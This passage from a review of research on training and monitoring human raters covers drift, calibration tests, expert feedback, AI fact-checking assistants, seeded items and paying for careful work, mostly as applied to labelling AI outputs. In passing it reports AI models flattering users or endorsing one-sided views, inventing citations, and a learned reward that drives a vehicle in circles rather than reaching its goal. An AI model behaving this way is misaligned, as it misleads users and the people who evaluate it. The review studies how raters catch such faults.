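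Raters can also improve over time. Lim's new markers improved as they worked. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that new raters' accuracy improved on average with experience, though some improved more than others.

Choi and Wolfe also measured the effect of an extra session with a mentor. It raised accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%, but had a smaller effect on the monitoring essays that raters scored during real work. They attribute the difference to the calibration test. Raters who fail it can't score that day, so their errors never appear in the monitoring results, and those who pass are already fairly accurate with or without extra training. If a company has a good calibration test, the main benefit of extra training may therefore be that more raters qualify to work on a given day, rather than that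 the scoring gets much better.

For preference labels, a rater who tires of reading closely and starts choosing the longer answer is a bigger problem than one who becomes stricter. The studies of lessons and school tests mainly tracked severity, so they offer little evidence of how often raters take such shortcuts.

### Telling drift from an artefact

One way to check for drift is to have raters rescore some of last year's answers and see whether the average has moved. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the usual version of this test can find drift where there is none, or miss it where it exists, because of how people choose the old answers. For example, they often take equal numbers from each score so that rare scores are well represented.

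Suppose raters give each answer a 1 or a 2. If one rater gives an answer a 1, another rater will also give it a 1 in 80% of cases, and the same is true of a 2. Nobody's standard has changed since last year. The company now picks 100 old answers for rescoring:

| Old answers chosen | Average last year | Average this year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | 1.50 | 1.50 | None |
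| 90 ones and 10 twos | 1.10 | 1.26 | More lenient |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | 1.90 | 1.74 | Stricter |

In the second row, 18 of the 90 ones become twos, but only 2 of the 10 twos become ones. The average rises because some of last year's ones were due to chance, and a second rater would have given a different score even then. A company makes the same mistake if it rechecks only the answers its raters flagged as harmful last month. At this level of agreement, 20 of every 100 flagged answers would lose their flag even if no rater had become more lenient.

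The remedy is to compare answers that got the same first score. If two people scored some of the answers last year, the company can take every answer that got a 1 from its first rater and compare the second rater's scores with the scores that similar answers get this year. In the example, 20% of the ones became twos both last year and this year, so there is no drift. The company repeats this for each score and combines the results, giving more weight to common scores. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 answers, Donoghue and Sgammato found that only this kind of comparison worked. It was good at detecting real drift and rarely indicated drift when there was none.

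The method works only if the company had some answers scored twice at the start, which is easy to arrange then but not a year later. The method can also show whether a new version of an AI judge scores differently from the old one, because Donoghue and Sgammato point out that comparisons of automated scoring systems face the same problem.

A company can find out which raters are drifting by using a version of the Rasch model that estimates each rater's severity separately for each day. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* applies such a model to ten raters who each scored 134 essays over four days. Each rater received the essays in a different random order, a precaution worth copying because a day of weak essays can otherwise look like a day of strict scoring.

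### How often to refresh

Very few studies have compared refresher schedules. Wendler and colleagues tested how often experienced raters need to recalibrate, but Thampy and colleagues found no study of refresher training for clinical examiners, even though many institutions require it. Anyone setting a schedule therefore has to infer it from studies of retention and drift.

There is little evidence that experienced raters who work steadily need daily calibration. Three scoring days between tests is safe, and a week seems reasonable if the company also uses seeded items in between. New raters need closer attention at the start, because Taplin and Reid's observers lost accuracy as soon as training ended and the classroom raters' severity shifted most in their first days. If the company can wait, it should spread new raters' practice over two or three weeks instead of one.

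After a break of a few days to two weeks, a short test on return is probably enough for most people, since trained raters in the two-week experiments still did better than untrained ones. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored a set of 75 responses. A test of ten responses gave the same pass or fail result as the full 75 in 87% of cases. Because the shorter test would misjudge about one rater in eight, a company should give raters who fail more items rather than dismiss them.

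It makes sense to give raters who have been away for a month or more some practice with the experts' scores and reasons before testing them. The evidence that training lasts that long is weak, and even raters who had completed their calibration essays were less accurate after long gaps. The practice items should be new to the raters, and the company will have to replace old items anyway as models change.

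These intervals are least certain for novices, who most need training. The physical therapists were new to examining, but their trial lasted a month and its final test reused old videos. Lim followed new markers for much longer, but they kept working throughout, so his results don't show what a novice forgets during a long break. Until someone tests this, a company could start by giving novices a short test every two or three working days, then lengthen the interval for each rater whose accuracy on seeded items doesn't drop.

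## Whether the findings hold for people who judge AI outputs

Most of the raters described so far could see what they needed to judge the work. An examiner can watch a student talk to a patient, and a marker can read the whole essay. But someone judging a chatbot's answer may need facts that the answer leaves out or gets wrong, and fluent writing can hide those omissions and errors.

None of the studies below randomly assigned raters of chatbot answers to receive expert feedback or no feedback, then compared their accuracy on new answers. Applying the older results to AI therefore means relying on experiments with other tasks and on projects that had no untrained group.

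### Teaching people a rule of preference

The best experiment on preference labels used a simple computer game instead of chatbot answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move costs one point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. People then chose which path they preferred in pairs of short paths.

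There are at least two sensible ways to choose between two paths. One rule, "partial return", counts only the points collected along the path. The other, "regret", is based on how good the decisions were, so a path that heads for the goal ranks above one that collects a coin while driving away from it. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to learn each rule and ten to learn neither. Each trained group learned to calculate its rule's measure, saw a detailed example and practised with feedback before labelling 50 pairs per person. In a second experiment, other people learned a rule in this game and then labelled paths in a new game, with a spaceship and different points.

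| Labels that matched the rule | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Partial return, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret, same game | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Regret, new game | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training in partial return changed people's choices a lot, and the change carried over to a game they had not trained on. Training in regret had a smaller effect, which disappeared in the new game. Untrained people already tended to follow the regret rule, so training had less room to change their choices. Regret is also harder to calculate, and people trained in it had more trouble concentrating in the second experiment.

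People did not have to agree with a rule to follow it. In the second experiment, people who learned partial return agreed with their rule less than people who learned regret agreed with theirs (4.8 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale), yet the partial return group's labels moved much further. Some of the examiners at Keele, by contrast, dismissed the panel's view. The difference may be that nobody's professional judgement was at stake in a game about coins.

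Clearer wording may explain part of the gain, because the trained groups also answered a differently worded question. Another experiment changed only the wording, from asking which path people preferred to asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Matches with the partial-return rule rose from 54.8% to 65.2%, about half the gain from training in the same game. A similar change aimed at regret had no effect. A company should therefore try rewording its question before it pays for training. The published tests also overstate the certainty of all these figures, because they treat hundreds of labels from nine or ten people per group as independent.

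The researchers then learned reward functions from the labels and tested how well each one guided a vehicle. Labels from people trained in regret led to near-perfect driving more often than labels from untrained people. In the first game, labels from people trained in partial return followed the rule much more closely than untrained people's labels but led to worse driving.

This probably happened because the pairs of paths left out necessary information. Suppose two paths each have three moves, and a learned reward function adds one point per move instead of subtracting one. Each path's total rises by six, so the difference between them stays the same and the function predicts the same labels. But a vehicle that gets points for moving can score higher by driving around forever than by reaching the goal. The labels can reveal this mistake only if some pairs include a path that reaches the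 goal early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, which a computer had labelled by the rule, near-perfect driving became more common.

In the new game, training people in either rule led to better reward functions, even though training in regret had not changed how well their labels matched the rule. The researchers compared the reward functions by looking at graphs, without a statistical test, so the differences between groups may be partly due to chance. The evidence that training changes labels is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model.

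### Clinical trainees and chatbot answers

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) studied people who judged real chatbot answers. Five AI models answered messages from people in counselling, and the researchers wanted to know whether the answers helped users think for themselves or did the thinking for them. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology coded 20 features of the messages and answers, such as how directive an answer was and whether its empathy fitted what the user said. Three experts agreed on the reference codes.

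The students coded one set of items, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and coded again. Across all seven, the average share of codes that matched the experts' rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. Six students improved, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped this student from the project. They report an average gain of 4.6 points for the remaining six, compared with 3.8 for all seven.

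The students scored different items in the two rounds, according to the appendix. The counts are consistent with this, since each user message and its five answers produced 80 codes and each round had 400, so ten messages were enough for five in each round. Because the items were new, the students could not have simply remembered the right codes, but the second set may have been easier. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the 3.8 points came from the workshop. The researchers could have controlled for difficulty by giving half the students the sets in reverse order.

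These gains are modest, like those in the older research. They are more relevant to professionals labeling in their own field than to ordinary AI raters, because all seven students had clinical training and mainly had to learn how the experts applied the codes.

### Practice without expert answers

Ordinary raters get plenty of practice, but it may not make them agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people read AI-written dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager, and labelled the techniques used from a list of 20, such as flattery. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and 15 were teenagers, parents or teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again.

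Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and went from 0.290 to 0.286 among the non-experts. For everyone together it rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. All groups became more certain of their answers, so the non-experts gained confidence without agreeing more. A company that asks raters whether they have improved would therefore be misled.

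This is weak evidence against expert feedback because the annotators received none on their labels. They had training in the definitions at the start, and the calibration session after the first 30 dialogues deliberately used no example texts. The study also had no reference labels, so it cannot show whether anyone became more accurate.

Markiewicz and colleagues report one indirect sign of improvement. A language model given 30 examples from the final round predicted the labels in the main set slightly better than one given examples from the first round (an overlap of 0.536 against 0.521). But the same people had labelled the main set just before the final round, so their final-round labels may have resembled the main-set labels more closely whether or not those were right.

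### Why rising agreement can mislead

A rise in agreement after calibration meetings is hard to interpret, though many labelling projects report it as a sign that the meetings worked. Two recent projects show why. Neither involved judging AI outputs, but both used the same routine as many AI projects, in which people label a batch, discuss their disagreements, revise the instructions and label another batch.

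*DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) had people label the emotions in recordings of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Kappa rose from 0.094 in the first batch to 0.313 after a workshop, then fell to 0.231 in the third. Each batch contained new recordings, and the raters changed from clinicians in the first batch to a mainly technical team in the third. The discussions also produced a stronger "Default to Neutral" rule, under which raters were to go by the speaker's voice when emotional words came in a flat tone. The workshop may have helped, but any of these changes could also have affected kappa.

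Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, had the same two annotators label the psychological defences in messages from people seeking support. Each of the four rounds used ten new dialogues, and the annotators updated the codebook between rounds. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667 in successive rounds. In the final project it was 0.639, but by then both annotators could see suggestions from the same AI system, which may have raised their agreement.

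A new rule can raise agreement while making the labels worse. In an invented example, two raters check 100 answers for excessive flattery, and experts consider 30 of them excessive. At first, each rater judges 80% of those 30 and 80% of the other 70 correctly, and the two make their mistakes independently. After a meeting, they adopt a simpler rule and flag every answer that contains a compliment. Twenty answers do, but the experts consider only ten of those excessive. Because both raters apply the rule perfectly, their expected agreement rises from 68% to 100%, while their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

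| | Before the new rule | After the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raters match each other | 68% (kappa 0.32) | 100% (kappa 1) |
| Each rater matches the experts | 80% (kappa 0.56) | 70% (kappa 0.21) |

The raters now miss 20 of the 30 flattering answers, including all those that flatter the user by agreeing with a bad idea instead of paying a compliment.

Using new items in each round can also make progress harder to see. In Baes, Kang and colleagues' *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), four annotators worked through four rounds of news articles and Reddit posts. The first random samples contained little stigma, so the researchers later searched for it, partly by choosing posts on which AI models disagreed. Such posts are probably harder to judge, so agreement could have fallen even if the annotators were improving.

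To show that a meeting improved accuracy, a company needs reference items that it kept out of the discussion and that experts labeled under the final rule. Raters should judge a randomly chosen set of these items before the meeting and the others after it. If the rule changes, the company also has to decide whether the new one is better, because agreement between raters can't show that.

### A missing standard and missing knowledge

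Raters may lack the experts' standard, their knowledge of the subject, or both. Feedback on a few examples can teach raters the standard much more easily than it can teach them the subject.

For example, a company may want its chatbot to praise only what the user has done well. A user sends it a plan for a café. In answer A, the chatbot calls the plan brilliant and sure to succeed, then makes two suggestions. In answer B, it says that the location is a good choice but the plan leaves out the rent. A non-expert rater picks A because it is friendlier and has more advice. The experts pick B and explain that nothing in the plan supports "sure to succeed".

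The rater can check this reason herself, because the plan and both answers are in front of her. When the next user sends in a poem, the rater can again compare the praise with the work. She also needs an example where the work is excellent and the warmer answer is right, or she may learn to choose the colder answer every time. A handful of varied examples could plausibly change how she judges thousands of answers.

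Now suppose a parent asks about a medicine for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The correct dose of this invented medicine is 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, split into two doses, so the child should get 100 milligrams twice a day. Answer A gives that dose. Answer B says 200 milligrams twice a day, double the correct amount, and adds sensible advice about taking it with food. The rater knows that the company wants safe and accurate answers, but she doesn't know the dose, so she picks Answer B because it is more thorough.

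The experts can tell her that B forgot to split the daily amount. She will then get this medicine right, but the next question is about another medicine, for which the correct amount is 10 milligrams per kilogram in each dose. This time 200 milligrams is right, and if she applies the earlier correction, she will mark it wrong. She learns about one medicine at a time from the feedback, and a company can't afford to go through them all.

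Feedback can still teach her to check whether a figure is per dose or per day, look it up in an approved source, and mark the item "can't tell" if she doesn't understand what she finds. She won't know the right dose, but she will stop guessing, and the company can send the item to a pharmacist.

The share of pairs that require specialist knowledge limits how much a course can improve accuracy. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pairs depend on the company's standard and 20 on specialist knowledge. A new rater who gets 60% of the company-standard pairs right and guesses on the specialist pairs has an overall accuracy of 58%. A good course that raises her to 85% on the company-standard pairs brings her to 78% overall, and even a perfect course would leave her at 90%. If the wrong answers about medicine tend to be better written, she will do worse than guessing on those pairs, and the limit will be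 below 90%.

A company can run a small test to find out which problem it has. It gives new raters pairs of outputs that raters often get wrong. Some of the new raters also see the rule and an explained example, while others see the relevant fact. If the rule and example raise accuracy, the company should train its raters. If only the fact raises accuracy, it needs reference material or specialists.

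### What non-experts miss in AI answers

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared how ordinary people and clinically trained raters judged a subtle kind of flattery. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers recorded whether each answer comforted the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own account of who or what was to blame.

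The friend and therapist personas both comforted users more than the model did without instructions. The friend also endorsed users' accounts more often and offered other views less, while the therapist did the opposite. Chi and colleagues worry that a warm answer like the friend's could strengthen an angry person's one-sided view of a quarrel. Ordinary raters found the two personas about equally helpful and desirable, so these raters' preference labels would do little to discourage endorsement.

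The researchers also asked ordinary raters directly whether an answer endorsed the user's account. By majority vote, the raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly cleared 86% of the answers without one. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 answers contained an endorsement, the raters would miss 120 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 700. The 60% already reflects several people's combined judgements, so hiring more raters like them would probably not help much.

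People seem to lack a standard more than they lack knowledge. Anyone can read the endorsement in the answer, but people may take it for ordinary kindness. Two AI judges that used the researchers' rubric agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, which suggests that the text contains most of what a judge needs. If so, a few explained examples should help people notice the endorsement, although Chi and colleagues did not test training.

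*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes similar errors in ratings of supportive conversations. In some conversations, one crowd worker thought a reply dismissed the other person's feelings while another thought it showed understanding. No two experts disagreed this way about those conversations. The researchers suspect that crowd workers paid too little attention to the context. Feedback might change that habit, but the researchers picked their detailed examples because the crowd differed sharply from the experts, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

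Experts can miss false statements even in their own subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars who tested an AI system for academic questions overlooked made-up citations. The researchers suggest that the scholars did not know how often language models invent references, and that checking each one took too long in a limited session. A single warning could fix the first problem. Even people who know the subject well would still have the second, and a tool that looks up references would help them more than another lesson.

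### Whether AI help can supply the knowledge

Raters who lack a fact can look it up, and an AI system can help them find it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Online workers with no special skill in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their judgments with labels from a group of high-quality raters.

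They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out useful quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, measuring confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences, they used the people's majority verdict instead.

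| Who gave the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% | |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence for the people | 91.3% | about 85% |

The last figure follows from the others if the AI judged the same sentences in both cases. It means people with the evidence got about 38 more of the uncertain sentences right than people without it. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the study tested unassisted people in its first round and drew the assisted groups later from the same pool of workers.

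The people without assistance could already search the web, but they still had to find the right page and notice the relevant passage. The AI system did both for the people it assisted and left the verdict to them.

The researchers tried ten versions of the assistant. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence as well as search results and quotations. This was especially harmful on the uncertain sentences, where copying the AI would have given the right answer only 60.5% of the time. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

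As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A company that gives its raters an assistant should therefore keep comparing them with a group that works without one.

AI critiques, which point out possible faults in an answer, have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the systems had information the judges lacked, as would be the case for a rater who doesn't know the right dose. In research on disinformation, written explanations from an AI made non-experts more accurate but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

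For the child's medicine, evidence alone could be enough. If the assistant shows the rater a line from a prescribing guide that gives the daily amount and says to split it in two, she can do the arithmetic. The quotation would help less if the child also had a kidney problem and it didn't cover that, because the rater wouldn't know that anything was missing. This kind of help is easiest to give for sentences that a web page can confirm, but a legal argument or a treatment plan can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

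Even in the fact-checking study, most of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked. Going by the study's figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged alone, while people who had the evidence were wrong about roughly 42 of the sentences they judged. Giving those people better training or tools could therefore remove at most a quarter of the errors.

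## What a few experts can supervise: numbers, errors and monitoring

Whether it is better to spend money on teaching raters or on more labels depends on whether the raters' mistakes are random or shared. Extra labels cancel out random mistakes, such as slips at the end of a long shift, but they repeat mistakes that most raters make.

### When more labels can replace training

Suppose 60% of people who read two answers carefully prefer A, but raters record the wrong choice at random 30% of the time. A then wins 54% of the recorded comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4. If training cuts the error rate to 25%, A wins 55% of them and its lead is 5 points.

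In general, random errors at rate e multiply every lead by 1 − 2e. The uncertainty in a percentage falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to

1 / (1 − 2e)²

This figure is 6.25 at the untrained raters' error rate of 30% and 4 at the trained raters' 25%, so the trained raters need 36% fewer labels to measure A's lead equally well. Half a million of their labels measure it as well as about 780,000 from untrained raters. If the errors are random, the company can choose whichever option is cheaper. Buying more labels becomes impractical only when raters are close to guessing. At an error rate of 45% the figure is 100, so the company would need 25 times as many labels as at 25%.

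### When training makes the average worse

The calculation changes if raters tend to make the same mistakes. When n raters score the same answer, the error in their average has a variance of

s² × [ r + (1 − r) / n ]

where s² is the variance of one rater's error and r is the correlation between two raters' errors. The part that raters don't share, s²(1 − r), shrinks as the company adds raters. The shared part, s² × r, stays the same however many it hires.

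In this invented example, training reduces each rater's error variance from 1 to 0.6. But the raters all learn from the same experts and pick up the experts' mistakes, so the correlation between the raters' errors rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Raters averaged | Error variance before training | Error variance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
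| No limit | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Training made every rater more accurate but made the average of five raters less accurate, because it cut the individual part of the error from 0.90 to 0.36 and raised the shared part from 0.10 to 0.24. The lower rows matter even to a company that buys only one label per pair, because a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, which averages over many raters and leaves the mistakes they share.

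The usual checks would miss this problem, because if the experts wrongly prefer cautious answers, their reference scores reflect that preference, and raters who copy it will look more accurate. To detect this, the company needs some items scored by people who had no part in the training, or questions whose answers it can verify independently.

The same formula also gives the best argument for expert feedback, which is that recalibration helps most when raters share a mistake that the experts don't make. Suppose raters start out sharing a bias toward long answers, with s² at 1 and r at 0.4. The average of five raters then has an error variance of 0.52, and adding raters can't bring it below 0.40. If experts who don't share the bias teach the raters to resist it, and s² falls to 0.6 and r to 0.1, the error variance for five raters drops to 0.17.

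AI judges raise a similar problem when their outputs are highly correlated, and Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving such judges less weight. A company could likewise avoid treating five raters who learned from the same examples as five independent opinions. If each pair of raters' errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging all five would reduce error only about as much as averaging two independent raters.

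### A budget for five experts

In a hypothetical project, 500 raters each produce 1,000 labels. A label takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, so each label costs $1. Five experts, at $150 an hour, prepare 200 reference items. The company uses 40 of these for training, 10 for a calibration test and 150 as seeded items, which make up 5% of each rater's work.

| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
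| Five experts score 200 items separately, at six minutes each | 100 hours | $15,000 |
| The five discuss 60 disputed items for five minutes each | 25 hours | $3,750 |
| One expert explains the scores of the 40 training items | 10 hours | $1,500 |
| 500 raters take a two-hour course and test | 1,000 hours | $20,000 |
| Each rater judges 50 seeded items | 1,250 hours | $25,000 |
| Total | | $65,250 |

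The experts work for 135 hours in all, and would need no more time with 5,000 raters. Having one expert recheck 5% of the raters' ordinary labels instead would take 2,500 hours, because none of the checks could be reused.

If the company had spent the money for the experts and the course on more labels, it could have had about 540,000 from untrained raters, instead of the 475,000 new labels it has from trained raters after subtracting the seeded items. If errors are random and untrained raters make them 30% of the time, the course is worth its cost once it cuts the error rate to 28.7%. Most of the gains that researchers have measured are much larger than those 1.3 points, so a two-hour course is probably worthwhile in a project of this size. It would probably not be if each rater produced only 50 labels before leaving, since the course would then cost nearly as much as the labels.

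### What fifty seeded items can show

Fifty seeded items give only a rough idea of how accurate one rater is. If her true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of her score is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 50, or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 12 points either way, so a rater who scores 76% could be mediocre or very good. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 290 seeded items, more than a quarter of her work.

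This makes strict cutoffs unfair. If all 500 raters were exactly 75% accurate, about 28 of them would still get 32 or fewer of the 50 items right by chance. A manager who dismissed everyone below 65% would lose those good raters and have to train their replacements.

Seeded items are much better at catching people who aren't trying. Someone who picks between two answers at random gets about 25 of the 50 right. Flagging everyone who gets 30 or fewer right would catch 94% of such people and only about 1% of raters who are 75% accurate.

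With 150 seeded items in circulation, about 167 raters judge each one, which is enough to measure the share who get it wrong to within about 7 percentage points. If most raters fail an item, they may share a blind spot, the instructions may be unclear, or the reference score may be wrong. An expert can investigate in ten minutes, and correcting the problem could improve thousands of labels. The experts' time is better spent on these items than on determining whether one rater scores 72% or 78%.

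### Short tests and pass marks

Many projects test raters before they start, often with very few items. Ricker-Pedley's GRE study partly supports this practice. After the calibration test, its 45 raters scored 100 more responses, and those who had done well on the test were generally more accurate. The 75-item test predicted later accuracy better than shorter tests did, although even a ten-item test correlated reasonably well with it. Failing anyone who gave a badly wrong score made test results correlate more strongly with later exact agreement, but it made short tests much worse at sorting raters into passes and fails.

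A calculation shows why length matters. It assumes that all items are equally hard and that a rater needs 80% to pass.

| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of getting at least 8 of 10 | Chance of getting at least 60 of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 38% | 4% |
| 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 90% | 93% | Over 99% |

The ten-item test lets in more than a third of raters who are only 70% accurate. Neither test can reliably sort people close to the pass mark, but mistakes about them matter less. A company could use ten items to turn away the clearly unsuitable, then use seeded items in the first weeks of work to assess those who pass.

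Recent projects have set their pass marks in different ways. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) required 80% on a ten-item test from the undergraduates who checked questions for AI tutors, and 80% on a quiz from the crowd workers who followed. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-speaking language models, required a 0.7 match with reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. Reading the comments takes longer, but it separates people who misunderstood the rule from people who applied it sensibly to a debatable case.

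*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled the sentiment of comments on Bangladesh's July uprising. Candidates needed a kappa of at least 0.65 to join, and all 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Seeded items then made up 2% of their work. When an annotator's agreement fell below the threshold, the researchers paused her, retrained her on the kind of case she had got wrong, tested her again and reviewed her earlier labels. The procedure is sensible, but at 2% a rater who does 1,000 labels sees only 20 seeded items, and the margin of error around a 75% result is 19 points.

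A project can also save the experts' time by checking annotators against a model. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a model relabelled all 5,440 records that people had checked in a collection of car adverts. The researchers had decided in advance to flag an annotator only if her labels agreed poorly with both the model's and her colleagues'. Too few records had labels from two people for this rule to flag anyone, so the researchers removed the two of 44 annotator accounts that agreed least with the model. One had a kappa of 0.03 on six records and the other 0.23 on 24. Six records are very weak evidence, but the researchers read all the affected labels and found that the annotators using both accounts had misread the task.

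They then replaced the 30 labels with the model's own, and agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Replacing people's labels with the model's is bound to increase this agreement, so the rise isn't evidence of better labels. Agreement between people didn't change.

Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues carries a different risk, because they may be right. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows how to limit this risk. A separate team managed the study's graders and could exclude people for failed attention checks or low agreement, but not for reasons connected with the measures being compared. The team excluded one person. When the researchers put that person's 14 reviews back in, the main result moved from 72.4% to 72.3%.

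### Checking and paying for careful work

A rater may know the standard perfectly well and still not bother to apply it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company can detect this in preference labels and pay for care. In their model, a rater reads a certain share of pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance that her label matches an expert's is

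½ + 2 × care × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

where care is the share of pairs she reads carefully, p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and q is the chance that the expert does.

If the two answers are nearly equally good, p and q are close to ½ and the match rate is close to 50% no matter how hard the rater works. In three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the preference was unclear for most pairs. For these datasets, even under very favourable assumptions, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 of each rater's labels to judge her reliably. If the rater produces 1,000 labels a week, this saves little work compared with having the expert do the labelling. The fourth dataset had clearer pairs and needed far fewer checks.

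They suggest giving raters some pairs twice and checking whether the two labels match. Ghafouri and colleagues recommended such repeats for finding unstable preferences, but here the repeats are used to measure effort. In the model, the chance of a match is ½ + care × (1 − d) / 2, where d allows for careful raters who change their minds.

The table applies both formulas to invented pairs. It shows how many checks a company needs to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

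| What the company compares her label with | Match if always careful | Match if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's, on a close pair (p and q both 0.6) | 52.0% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
| An expert's, on a fairly clear pair (both 0.9) | 82.0% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| An expert's, on an obvious pair (p = 0.98, q = 1) | 98.0% | 88.4% | About 60 |
| Her own earlier label (d = 0.1) | 95.0% | 86.0% | About 110 |

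Repeated pairs and obvious pairs both work well for checking effort. Repeated pairs need no expert, and experts can pick out obvious pairs quickly. But neither kind can show whether a rater has learned the standard. A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself every time, and will get an obvious pair right whenever the better answer is also longer. A company that wants to check both effort and judgement should include some obvious pairs and some difficult ones on which the experts firmly agree, and score the two sets separately.

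Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of paying raters for care. A bonus scheme pays a fixed extra sum to a rater who passes enough checks, while a linear scheme raises her pay with each check she passes. They measured how far the company's result under each scheme falls short of the ideal case, in which it could observe care directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a little under half with a bonus and to a quarter with linear pay.

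A bonus for reaching a threshold gives only the raters near it much reason to try harder. Suppose a rater gets $100 for passing at least 38 of 50 checks. If she expects to pass 45, extra care earns her almost nothing, and if she expects to pass 25, she has no realistic hope of the bonus. For raters near the threshold, luck often decides who gets the bonus. Paying $2 for each check passed gives everyone the same reason to take care. An earlier analysis by other economists favoured bonuses, but it assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort, whereas a rater can be a little more or less careful.

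These theorems model a worker who weighs pay against effort. They leave out skill, so they don't address how to handle raters who try hard and still get the answers wrong. Paying raters to match experts also gives them a reason to guess what the experts want. That does little harm when the question is about a drug dose, but on a question of taste or politics, the company would be paying raters to hide their own views.

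### Supervision in practice

Raters already have reasons to hide disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argues that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of honest judgement, to avoid losing money. This harms a company even when it wants raters to follow its own standard. If an instruction is unclear or a reference score is wrong, the raters are likely to notice before the experts do, but they won't say so if they could lose work by objecting.

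Meetings to settle disagreements can add to the pressure. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, recommends holding them after people have independently labelled a batch chosen to be difficult, and naming a neutral expert beforehand to settle deadlocks. This is a good way to find gaps in the rules, but an agreed label doesn't show whether one rater persuaded another or just pressed her until she gave in. The sentiment project from Bangladesh kept both annotators' original labels, their confidence and the validator's decision, so its researchers could check later. Raters should also be able to keep disagreeing without losing pay.

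*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a press report on one of the largest projects, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Contractors read the user's request, write a summary of what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. The summaries are useful for calibration because a supervisor can see whether a rater and an expert who disagree understood the request differently or applied different standards to the reply.

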